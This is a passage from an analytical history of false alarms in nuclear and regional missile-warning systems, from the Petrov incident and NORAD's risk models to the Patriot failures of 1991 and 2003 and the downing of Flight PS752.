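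Some of Petrov's reasons offered less protection than they seem to. The small number of missiles helped him only because this fault produced few false launches. NORAD's simulated attack in 1979 had shown 1,400 missiles, and the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack. The picture was a useful check on the computer's analysis, but it came from the same satellite, so it could not replace confirmation by radar.

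It is also unclear how much Petrov relied on the picture. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from the Russian research institute PIR Center, points out inconsistencies in his interviews. In some, he said that the rules forbade him to use what the operators at the screens told him, but in others that their failure to see a missile had helped him decide.

### Sunlight and software

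Forden and colleagues reconstructed the positions of the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile field in Montana. They suggest that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the angles allowed them to act more like mirrors. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer counted one launch after another. The satellite's sideways view should have dimmed these reflections by lengthening the light's path through the atmosphere, but the clouds' height reduced this effect. American reviewers of MIDAS had feared this problem more than twenty years earlier.

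The cloud explanation was offered as a guess, and the geometry does not fully support it. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was about two in the afternoon in Montana, and the sun there was roughly 40 degrees above the horizon. A level mirror would have reflected the light upwards at 40 degrees, far above a satellite that was supposed to stay within about 12 degrees of the horizon. Clouds farther north, where the sun was lower, would fit the time better.

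Podvig reports that a high-level commission, which answered to the defence minister, also blamed difficult lighting, which it found had caused the software to misinterpret the signal. In Поздеев's volume, a colonel who represented the department that had ordered the system describes what was very probably the same inquiry. Votintsev chaired it for three days and nights, allowing the members almost no sleep. Savin was on leave. The developers' representatives tried to blame the crew, while Votintsev and his officers defended the crew and blamed the equipment and software.

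The colonel argued that the false detection had occurred when the area in the satellite's view was passing between daylight and darkness. He compared the effect to driving out of a dim tunnel into bright light. He proposed recording many such transitions and using the data to adjust the software to allow for them. Votintsev eventually agreed.

Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. If the colonel was describing the same inquiry, the developers did try to do this, but Petrov's commander argued against them.

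The colonel's remedy suggests that longer testing might have prevented the alarm, because engineers could have collected the same data before the system went on duty. But the satellites had been watching the missile bases since early 1981, and four equinoxes had passed without a known alarm of this kind. Another year of testing would have added only two more equinoxes, and engineers would also have needed the right clouds. Frequent breakdowns had reduced what they could learn during the long development. With two working satellites, each useful for six hours a day, they could observe for at most half of each day.

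The designers knew that reflected sunlight could blind a satellite and had planned overlapping coverage for that reason, but they apparently did not test thoroughly enough whether it could also look like a launch. A rule requiring two satellites to detect a launch before the computer issued an attack warning might have prevented the alarm, although the missing satellites would have made such a rule harder to apply.

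Forden and colleagues think that the Soviet Union introduced a geostationary satellite in 1984 in response to the alarm. The satellite, positioned over the eastern Atlantic, viewed the missile fields from a very different direction, so the same reflection was unlikely to affect both views. The alarm may have made its deployment more urgent, but the Soviet Union had registered its orbital position two years earlier. The military had put Oko on duty without this second view, which it already intended to add as a check.

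### How close the alarm came to war

In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says, slightly more cautiously, that his decision "may have saved the world". The popular account relies on Petrov's interviews for what happened at Serpukhov-15, and it assumes that his superiors would have retaliated if he had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, who described the American timetable for a launch decision, also argued that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they were told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

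Podvig accepts Petrov's account of the night and considers his judgement correct, but disputes the assumption. American plans included the option of launching on warning, and many people take it for granted that Soviet plans did too. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning around 1970 and rejected it. Their procedure, as Podvig reconstructs it, worked as follows:

1. The warning system raised an alarm, and several command centres assessed it.
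2. If the General Staff considered the alarm valid, its duty officer set up a conference call with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime the equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one.
4. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
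5. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could also decide not to.

One reason for waiting was that the Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so nothing could confirm a satellite's report until the missiles came within range of radars on its own territory. For this reason, Podvig now thinks the satellites added little usable time for a decision. He took a more favourable view in the article he wrote with Forden and Postol.

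Soviet leaders also expected to have enough missiles left after an attack to retaliate. According to one military document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would escape destruction, but these could still hit 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, though the procedure allowed a launch only after the first explosions.

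If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, at least three higher command centres would still have had to accept it as genuine. Podvig thinks they would probably have rejected it, because alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. At worst, the leaders would have issued the preliminary command.

The evidence for this view is strong on procedure but weaker on what would have happened that night. Podvig's account of the procedure relies largely on a book by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer, along with Soviet documents and interviews with former officials. Podvig acknowledges that there are almost no documents about the accidents themselves. He has found no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act on the alarm, but the surviving records might not show such preparations. Soviet forces were also technically able to launch on warning, so frightened leaders could have departed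 from the plan.

The preliminary command would also have carried some risk, because it would have allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A false alarm that led to this command would have removed one barrier to war, though further errors would still have been needed to start one. The evidence supports Podvig's conclusion that a catastrophe was very unlikely. Petrov's report may still have mattered, since nobody can know how the higher centres would have reacted to a confirmed attack.

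Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general whom PIR Center consulted, goes further and says the satellites were still in trial operation and had no connection to the system that controlled the nuclear forces. He adds that the officers on duty had little experience with them and could not have expected such an effect. His first statement is hard to reconcile with the system's formal acceptance nine months earlier, or with evidence that the alarm travelled automatically up the chain. Lata was writing 37 years later, and may have meant that commanders did not yet trust the satellites enough to act on their data alone, which would agree with Podvig.

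### Training data, a calibration run and a Norwegian rocket

The radars also produced false alarms. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the commander ran its operational computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the site sent an alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 engineers were using the path of an American missile for calibration when a computer processed it as a real attack.

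These errors closely resemble the one at NORAD in November 1979, when simulated data entered the live system. In both countries, staff used operational computers for tests or training, and the computers did not keep the artificial data separate from real data. The Soviet alarm of 1978 resulted mainly from a breach of procedure, and it could have happened with a better-tested radar too. Neither Soviet alarm led the General Staff to activate the retaliation procedure.

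On the morning of 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 km. A Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

Accounts of the rest of the incident are less reliable. The news agency Interfax, quoting a Defence Ministry source, reported that missile defences had intercepted the rocket. Russia had no such defences in the area, and the agency withdrew the story after about an hour. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, a communications terminal called Cheget, to consult military leaders during the incident.

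Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the terminal during the alarm. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. A message that Blair sent to Podvig in 2014 suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if Yeltsin did use it during the alarm, nobody claims that he sent the preliminary command.

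The main cause was a notification failure. Norway had announced the launch and the sea areas ships should avoid, but the information probably never reached the radar's operators. A missing launch notice had also caused the Titan II alarm at Moorestown in 1962. The Norwegian rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from Andøya. Haste is an unlikely explanation for the Norwegian case, because Olenegorsk had been a warning site for more than twenty years. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

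Oko was close to full strength in January 1995, so Russian officers could check that no missiles had left the American silos. But they could not use it to rule out a missile fired by a submarine in nearby waters, because it was not designed to detect one. A few newer satellites could watch for such launches in the Atlantic, but their programme was still experimental.

### Distrust as a safeguard

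Podvig argues that Soviet officers' long experience with unreliable equipment helped to protect them from its errors, because they were inclined to suspect a malfunction when a screen showed something implausible. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, while officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

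The deferred response made such scepticism less risky. An American officer who dismissed a real attack might deprive the president of the chance to launch before the silos were hit. A Soviet officer who did the same would delay a decision that, under the normal plan, did not have to result in a launch until warheads had exploded. Crews also expected a war to begin after a long crisis, which gave them another reason to doubt a sudden alarm, but this expectation would have offered much less protection against false alarms during an actual crisis.

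Distrusting the satellites could have been dangerous in a real attack. Oko was built to give leaders extra warning time, about 15 minutes by Forden and colleagues' estimate. Commanders who ignored the satellites until the radars confirmed their report would lose that time. A small opening strike against the leadership would also have looked much like the five-missile alert that Petrov dismissed.

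Delaying the preliminary command could have done more harm than any other delay. The command authorised the reserve command post to act if the leaders were killed, so they had to send it before an attack destroyed them or their communications. If they waited too long, surviving missile crews might have had no one able to give them a valid order. To guard against such a strike, the Soviet Union had built backup command centres and missiles that could transmit launch orders, but under the procedure Podvig describes, the reserve post still needed the preliminary command first.

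Officers also tend to distrust warning equipment less as it improves, because when they seldom see a false alarm they have less reason to question the next one. By the mid-1980s Votintsev regarded the satellites as the most reliable part of the warning system. Believing a false alarm may also have more serious consequences now, because Russia's published doctrine lists reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

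## 1984–1993: How analysts counted and explained false alarms

After the alerts of 1979 and 1980, outside researchers wanted to know how often NORAD had considered the possibility of an attack. NORAD released yearly counts of the conferences its officers had held. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives the figures for 1977 to 1983.

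| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Most of these conferences had little to do with danger. NORAD's commander convened a routine conference whenever a change to a sensor produced unusual data, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes a display conference as part of the normal response to a foreign missile launch. Officers discussed a possible threat 999 times in seven years, but they held only six threat assessment conferences, which brought in senior commanders, and no missile attack conferences, which would have brought in the president.

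The number of possible threats rose sixfold over the period, but Marsh attributes the rise to causes that do not imply a growing risk of war. NORAD was calibrating and testing more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Similarly, the absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 may not mean that warning failures had stopped. By 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm what the display showed, so a fault that led to a threat assessment conference in 1980 might no longer have done so. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without causing alerts.

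The counts also depend on how officials classified individual alarms. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* counts five threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, while NORAD's table lists four for all of 1979 and 1980. The extra one is probably the alarm of 6 June 1980, which the White House recorded as not reaching the level of a threat assessment conference, even though bomber crews had started their engines.

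Marsh calls all six threat assessment conferences false alarms and writes that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of them, which is wrong for at least two. The radar in Oregon was tracking a real rocket body in October 1979, and the March 1980 conference concerned a real Soviet missile, as Odom reported at the time.

### From counts to probabilities

Researchers who tried to estimate the risk of accidental war disagreed about what to count as a false alarm. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat, which would give a total of 255 for 1983. Marsh counted only displays that wrongly showed missiles heading for territory the United States defended, and there were none that year.

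Marsh then asked how often false alarms from two kinds of sensor might coincide, since American policy required both satellites and radar to confirm an attack. She assumed that false alarms occurred at random, independently of one another, about once a year. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and carrying out a launch order takes at least three. A second false alarm would therefore have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is

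27 / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.000051

At one alarm a year, this means one double false alarm about every 19,467 years. Marsh estimated that the wait could be as short as one year if the president were willing to launch on the report of a single kind of sensor.

Marsh regarded 19,467 years as a worst case, partly because her rate did not distinguish satellites from radars and so also counted two false alarms from the same kind of sensor. She also divided six alarms by six years, although the table covers seven. Correcting this lengthens the wait to about 26,500 years.

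The same formula gives a longer expected wait for submarine-launched missiles, 58,400 years, because their flight time of about 12 minutes leaves only nine minutes for a second alarm to begin. By this measure a submarine alarm is three times safer, even though it gives officers far less time to find a mistake. The formula includes only the chance that two alarms coincide, not how likely people are to believe them.

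The assumption of independence has a much larger effect. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from NORAD's computers, which handled reports from both satellites and radars. On 3 June a single chip produced false reports of both submarine-launched and land-based missiles. If one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both kinds of report, a double false alarm would occur about once a century.

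### Alarms during a crisis

Marsh's calculation also assumes peacetime. Blair found that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them were enough for a high-confidence warning. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses this rule to distinguish crises from calm periods. In a crisis, intelligence would already suggest that an attack was likely, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough to produce a high-confidence warning.

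American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban crisis. At Marsh's rate of one alarm a year, the chance of at least one alarm in that time is about 8%. The chance of a double alarm is about 1 in 240,000. Changing the rules for judging evidence can therefore remove most of the protection the calculation attributes to the second sensor.

The rate of alarms may also rise. The improvised network that watched Cuba in 1962 produced three false reports in its first five days, though none was as serious as the alarms that led to threat assessment conferences. Blair adds that NORAD worried so much about sabotage and jamming that, in a crisis, it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. Strategic Air Command reacted in much this way when its lines to the radars went dead during the 1961 Berlin crisis.

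Unrelated events can also look like parts of a single plan. In the survey *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Borning (1987) retells a case from the 1956 Suez crisis. In one night, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving towards the Mediterranean. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

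Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, focused on crises and reached a much more alarming result. They concluded from NORAD's data that, under a policy of launch on warning, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. In Sennott and Crissey's earlier model, as Marsh describes it, war begins if officers take longer to resolve an alarm than leaders can wait before losing their missiles.

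A simplified calculation shows how sensitive such a result can be. Suppose that possible threats arise at the 1983 rate throughout a 30-day crisis, which gives about 21. Suppose also that the times needed to resolve them follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are much longer. The chance that at least one lasts beyond the deadline is then

1 − exp(−21 × exp(−T / m))

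where T is the time available and m is the average time to resolve an alarm, both in minutes. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Wallace and colleagues, use 20.25 minutes as the most likely value of T for an American launch on warning against land-based missiles. They allow m to range from 1 to 6 minutes.

| Average time to resolve an alarm | Chance that one outlasts the deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 1 in 30 million |
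| 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| 6 minutes | 51% |

The estimated danger therefore ranges from negligible to overwhelming depending on a difference of a few minutes in one poorly known average. A conference that continues past the deadline is also doubtful evidence that leaders believe the warning. On 3 June 1980 the conference continued for about half an hour after officers had recognised the error, so a model based on conference length would count that night as a war.

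### Later models

Barrett and colleagues used ranges instead of single figures for most inputs, which makes the uncertainty easier to see. They had no historical cases of leaders receiving a convincing but mistaken warning in a crisis, so they treated every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. This lowered the average to one third.

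These averages come from a standard statistical rule for situations with almost no data, and contain very little information about presidents or generals. Even the single case is disputed, because Pavel Podvig doubts that President Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase during the alarm. Removing that case would raise the estimate for calm periods back to one half, even though the reason for removing it would be that the incident was less serious. The Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before launching suggests a lower estimate, since a warning alone should not have led to a launch.

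*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) also used Bayesian statistics, which update an initial estimate as evidence arrives. Lundgren combined false alarms and accidents with two other routes to nuclear war, an international crisis and a conventional war. He put the expected probability of nuclear war at more than 50% over 66 years, or about 1% a year if spread evenly. This figure does not isolate the risk from warning systems, and because no nuclear war occurred in those years, outcomes cannot confirm it.

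Engineers use similar methods to find weak points in nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, considers them promising for nuclear deterrence but warns that they are hard to transfer. Nobody can test a president's judgement thousands of times, as an engineer can test a valve. The models are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a date. Marsh's figures, for example, show how much protection a second sensor gives if it is independent of the first.

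The physicist Richard Garwin proposed that, if satellites detected a massive attack, the United States could launch about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them in flight with a coded signal. He calculated that the risk of random signals matching the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second, even if the missiles received 1,000 signals a minute. Borning accepted the arithmetic but objected that random signals were only one of many things that could go wrong. The proposal dropped the radar check, and Soviet officers could not have known that the 50 missiles flying towards them were unarmed.

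### Perrow and the reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for such failures in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a faulty valve and the operators' misunderstanding of it led to serious damage. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because of two features:

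- Complexity, in Perrow's sense, means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot easily see.
- Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it.

In a system with both features, small failures that would be harmless on their own eventually combine. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the way the system is built, not because it happens often.

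Missile warning fits this description fairly well. Thousands of components exchange data, and a missile's flight time puts a fixed limit on the time to respond. Borning thought the theory applied to nuclear command systems and treated the two superpowers' systems as coupled to each other. On 3 June 1980 one failed chip led about 100 American bomber crews to start their engines. If Soviet sensors had detected this and Soviet forces had raised their own alert, American officers might have taken that as confirmation of the original warning. The Pentagon saw no such response that night, but its officials would not rule out that another false alert could start a chain reaction.

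Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, took a more hopeful view, which became known as high-reliability theory. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. There, leaders put safety first, crews trained constantly, junior staff could act when they saw a problem, and people learned from small errors. Backups compensated for individual mistakes. If one check misses an error one time in ten, three such checks, if independent, will all miss it only one time in a thousand.

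Perrow's supporters doubt that the checks are independent. A backup adds parts and connections, and some of these create new faults. Borning found examples in civilian engineering. The first space shuttle carried four identical main computers and a fifth with different software, so that one failure would not endanger the flight. A timing error between the computers delayed its first launch. Programmers had introduced the error while correcting an earlier one, and it had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the system was switched on. At the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama, a fire in one cable tray in 1975 disabled many safety systems meant to back each other up.

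### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan wrote his history of the Cuban radar network as part of a test of these two theories, published in 1993. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour high-reliability theory, so Sagan looked for less visible evidence. High-reliability theory predicted that the records would show backups working as intended and organisations learning honestly from their errors. Perrow's theory predicted that they would show unexpected interactions, backups that caused trouble, and reports that concealed it.

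Sagan found much more of the second kind of evidence than he had expected. For example, a bomber on watch near Thule crashed in 1968. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base, it could have destroyed the radar and cut communications at the same moment, producing the same signs as an attack and causing the kind of false warning the bomber was there to prevent.

The 1980 chip failure follows the same pattern. The faulty chip turned zeros into false missile counts, and those zeros were there only because NORAD sent routine messages to check its lines.

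The records, including the official report that left out the Cuban network's false alarms, also supported Sagan's doubts about whether defence officials learned from such errors. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than admit faults in the organisation, and came to think of the system as "foolproof".

A defender of high-reliability theory could point out that the Air Force quickly arranged launch notices after the Titan II alarm in 1962. NORAD also corrected the known faults after June 1980, and no threat assessment conferences followed in the next three years, though new rules for calling conferences may explain part of that drop. Sagan had also searched for failures, which usually leave more records than uneventful periods.

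Both theories are hard to disprove completely. Perrow's supporters can attribute decades without a war to luck, and their opponents can say that an organisation that fails was not highly reliable. Sagan's narrower finding, that safeguards can create new failures, is easier to check and better supported. It does not mean that safeguards do more harm than good. In June 1980, a second source of data, sent directly to Strategic Air Command, helped to expose the error.

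### The argument that every alarm was caught

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that because of human safeguards there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Every American alarm ended without a launch, and Borning agreed with most other reviewers that the United States had been "nowhere near" firing its missiles. He worried more about a combination of errors and alerts during a crisis than about an isolated computer fault or operator's mistake, which he thought was probably not the main risk of nuclear war.

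The record supports Brown's confidence in the officers but not his claim of "no chance". If the safeguards failed 39% of the time, they would still handle six alarms in a row correctly about one time in twenty. Six successes therefore rule out only a very poor system. The hundreds of lesser conferences add little evidence, because most never tested whether officers would reject a convincing false warning.

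The successes also came mostly in quiet periods, and the last stages of the procedure remain untried. Borning repeats a story about General Paul Wagoner, then in charge of NORAD's combat operations, showing a writer the special telephone to the Pentagon that would have carried a missile attack conference. Wagoner picked it up and nothing happened. He later explained that he had not known to dial 0 for the operator.

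### Whether slower development would help

If high-reliability theory is right, haste does harm by removing what makes an organisation reliable. The crews watching Cuba lacked enough training, time to learn from small errors before the system went on duty and, at first, a working backup radar. A slower schedule should allow a programme to provide all three.

If Perrow is right, extra time would help less. A long trial exposes faults that appear in ordinary use, such as the false alarm caused by the moonrise at Thule, but it cannot expose every combination of failures. Some arise only when two rivals have their forces on high alert, and Borning noted that nobody could safely create such conditions for a test. A long programme may also take on more requirements and become more complex. NORAD's huge 427M system was developed slowly, yet test data still reached the warning displays.

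The schedule still matters under Perrow's theory. Borning cites an estimate that a software repair has a 20–50% chance of introducing a new error. If repairing each new error carries the same risk, correcting 100 original faults will take between 125 and 200 repairs on average. A slower schedule may not reduce that number, but it lets engineers make more of the repairs before anyone depends on the system. Borning also observes that systems that are still being changed fail more often than stable ones, which is an argument against relying on a warning system while engineers are finishing it.

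Loosening the coupling may help more than adding months of testing. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command stopped alerting its bombers on a single indication of attack, and the separate test facility kept experiments away from operational displays. The Soviet plan to wait for explosions gave officers more room for error than any improvement to the satellites' software could have. None of these measures required a slow programme, but a hurried one is more likely to postpone a separate test facility or a second sensor. Launch on warning tightens the coupling because officers must find any mistake within the flight time of the supposed incoming missiles.

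## 1991–2023: Regional and public missile warning set up at short notice

NORAD's officers had several minutes to question the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980, and the people who judged the warnings did not control the missiles. A crew defending against short-range missiles may have about a minute, and the same crew identifies the target and fires at it. Civil authorities also have little time to warn the public. Since 1991, governments have adapted, moved or revived several missile-defence and public-warning systems soon after a new threat appeared. Official inquiries into their failures often contain enough detail to distinguish the effects of urgency from faults in design, training and procedure.

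### The clock at Dhahran

The designers of the Patriot, a mobile American air-defence system, expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Army placed Patriots in fixed positions in Saudi Arabia, and later in Israel, to stop Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Scuds flew at about five times the speed of sound, more than twice as fast as the targets the Patriot was designed to hit. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot had never defended against Scuds before, and engineers changed its software six times between August 1990 and February 1991.

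On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The attack also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The nearby Alpha Battery, which protected Dhahran's air base, had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

The failure began with how the Patriot confirmed a target. When the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's velocity and the time of the detection to predict where it should appear next. It then processed only echoes from a limited region around that point, called the range gate. A second detection inside the gate confirmed the Scud.

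The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100...), and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a conversion that kept 23 binary places and cut off the rest, which makes one tenth equal to

838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

This is too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to

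3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

GAO calculated how far the range gate would move as the error grew.

| Running time | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 hours | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 hours | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for the Patriot to track a Scud. It could no longer do so once the gate had moved by half its width, which on GAO's figures happened after about 20 hours.

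A rounding error made the Patriot's clock wrong by one part in a million, which should have had little effect. The prediction depends on the interval between two times, and if the computer converts both in the same way, almost all of the error cancels out. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel suggested in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers adapting the Patriot to faster targets during the war had added a more accurate conversion, but not everywhere the program needed it. In his account, the computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the error no longer canceled and became serious.

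The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli units recorded data from their Patriots, whereas American commanders had decided not to use portable recorders because they feared that these might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so it would reach the critical 50% after

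8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours

Nobody in the Army made this calculation. Officials assumed that other users did not run their Patriots for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Alpha Battery must have begun its last run that day or earlier. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

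The Army used the Patriot for an unfamiliar task and kept changing its software during the war because the need was urgent. Postponing the deployment until the software was perfect would have left the same barracks without any defence. The Army could instead have told operators to restart the computer every eight hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, which would have kept the gate close enough to its target. The Army also ran an endurance test after the war, and a test lasting little more than a day could have revealed the fault beforehand.

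At Dhahran, the Patriot system missed an attack. Unlike the moonrise error at Thule, the Patriot's fault raised no alarm, and it grew while the system appeared to be working normally.

### Aircraft mistaken for missiles in 2003

The Patriot performed much better against missiles when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were protecting. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. However, Patriot crews fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen.

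The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the pilot began to descend, the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

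The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile found worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The aircraft should still have been able to identify itself. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar site sends a coded question and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The battery sent an encrypted Mode 4 question and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used the simpler Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

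The hurried deployment may have caused the missing codes. The battery had gone on duty while its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It could contact its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which made it harder to obtain the codes and left the crew with limited information about the surrounding air traffic. The inquiry thought that a better-informed crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

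US Central Command's investigation put more emphasis on the Tornado, attributing the misidentification to its transponder and finding that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules without negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes, along with Patriot training, which taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

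On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). According to the Defense Science Board, the computers classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The board cautioned that the data were often too sparse to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

The board considered the Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for this war. A heavy missile attack might require the speed of automatic operation, but in Iraq the nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 Patriot units in the area, the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, two mistaken attacks would amount to one error per million observations. Yet two of the eleven targets engaged, about 18%,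 were friendly. When real attacks are this rare, even a very low error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken, as in strategic warning.

The board also found that the links between major air-defence systems, including Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships, were inadequate. The systems lacked the connections and software to share and match their tracks routinely, though commanders tended to assume that they did so. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

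Haste cannot explain most of these faults. Many exercises had already shown that Mode 4 performed poorly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for the past 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened. Over that period, which began around the time of the Dhahran attack, the Army had become better at avoiding missed attacks but had not paid enough attention to false alarms.

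The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. More human control takes time, and it helps only if the crew has other information. The crew that fired on the Tornado could have overruled their computer, but their training encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, and they had little such evidence.

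### Flight PS752

An Iranian crew made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. Five days earlier, an American drone strike had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Early on the 8th, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It put its air defences on high alert in case the United States struck back, but did not close its airspace to airliners.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 left Tehran for Kyiv at 6:12 that morning. Within about three minutes, a Revolutionary Guards unit began firing at it with a Tor, a Russian-made short-range air-defence system. The unit launched two missiles about half a minute apart, and all 176 people on board died. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault in the aircraft until 11 January, when the government admitted that its forces had shot it down.

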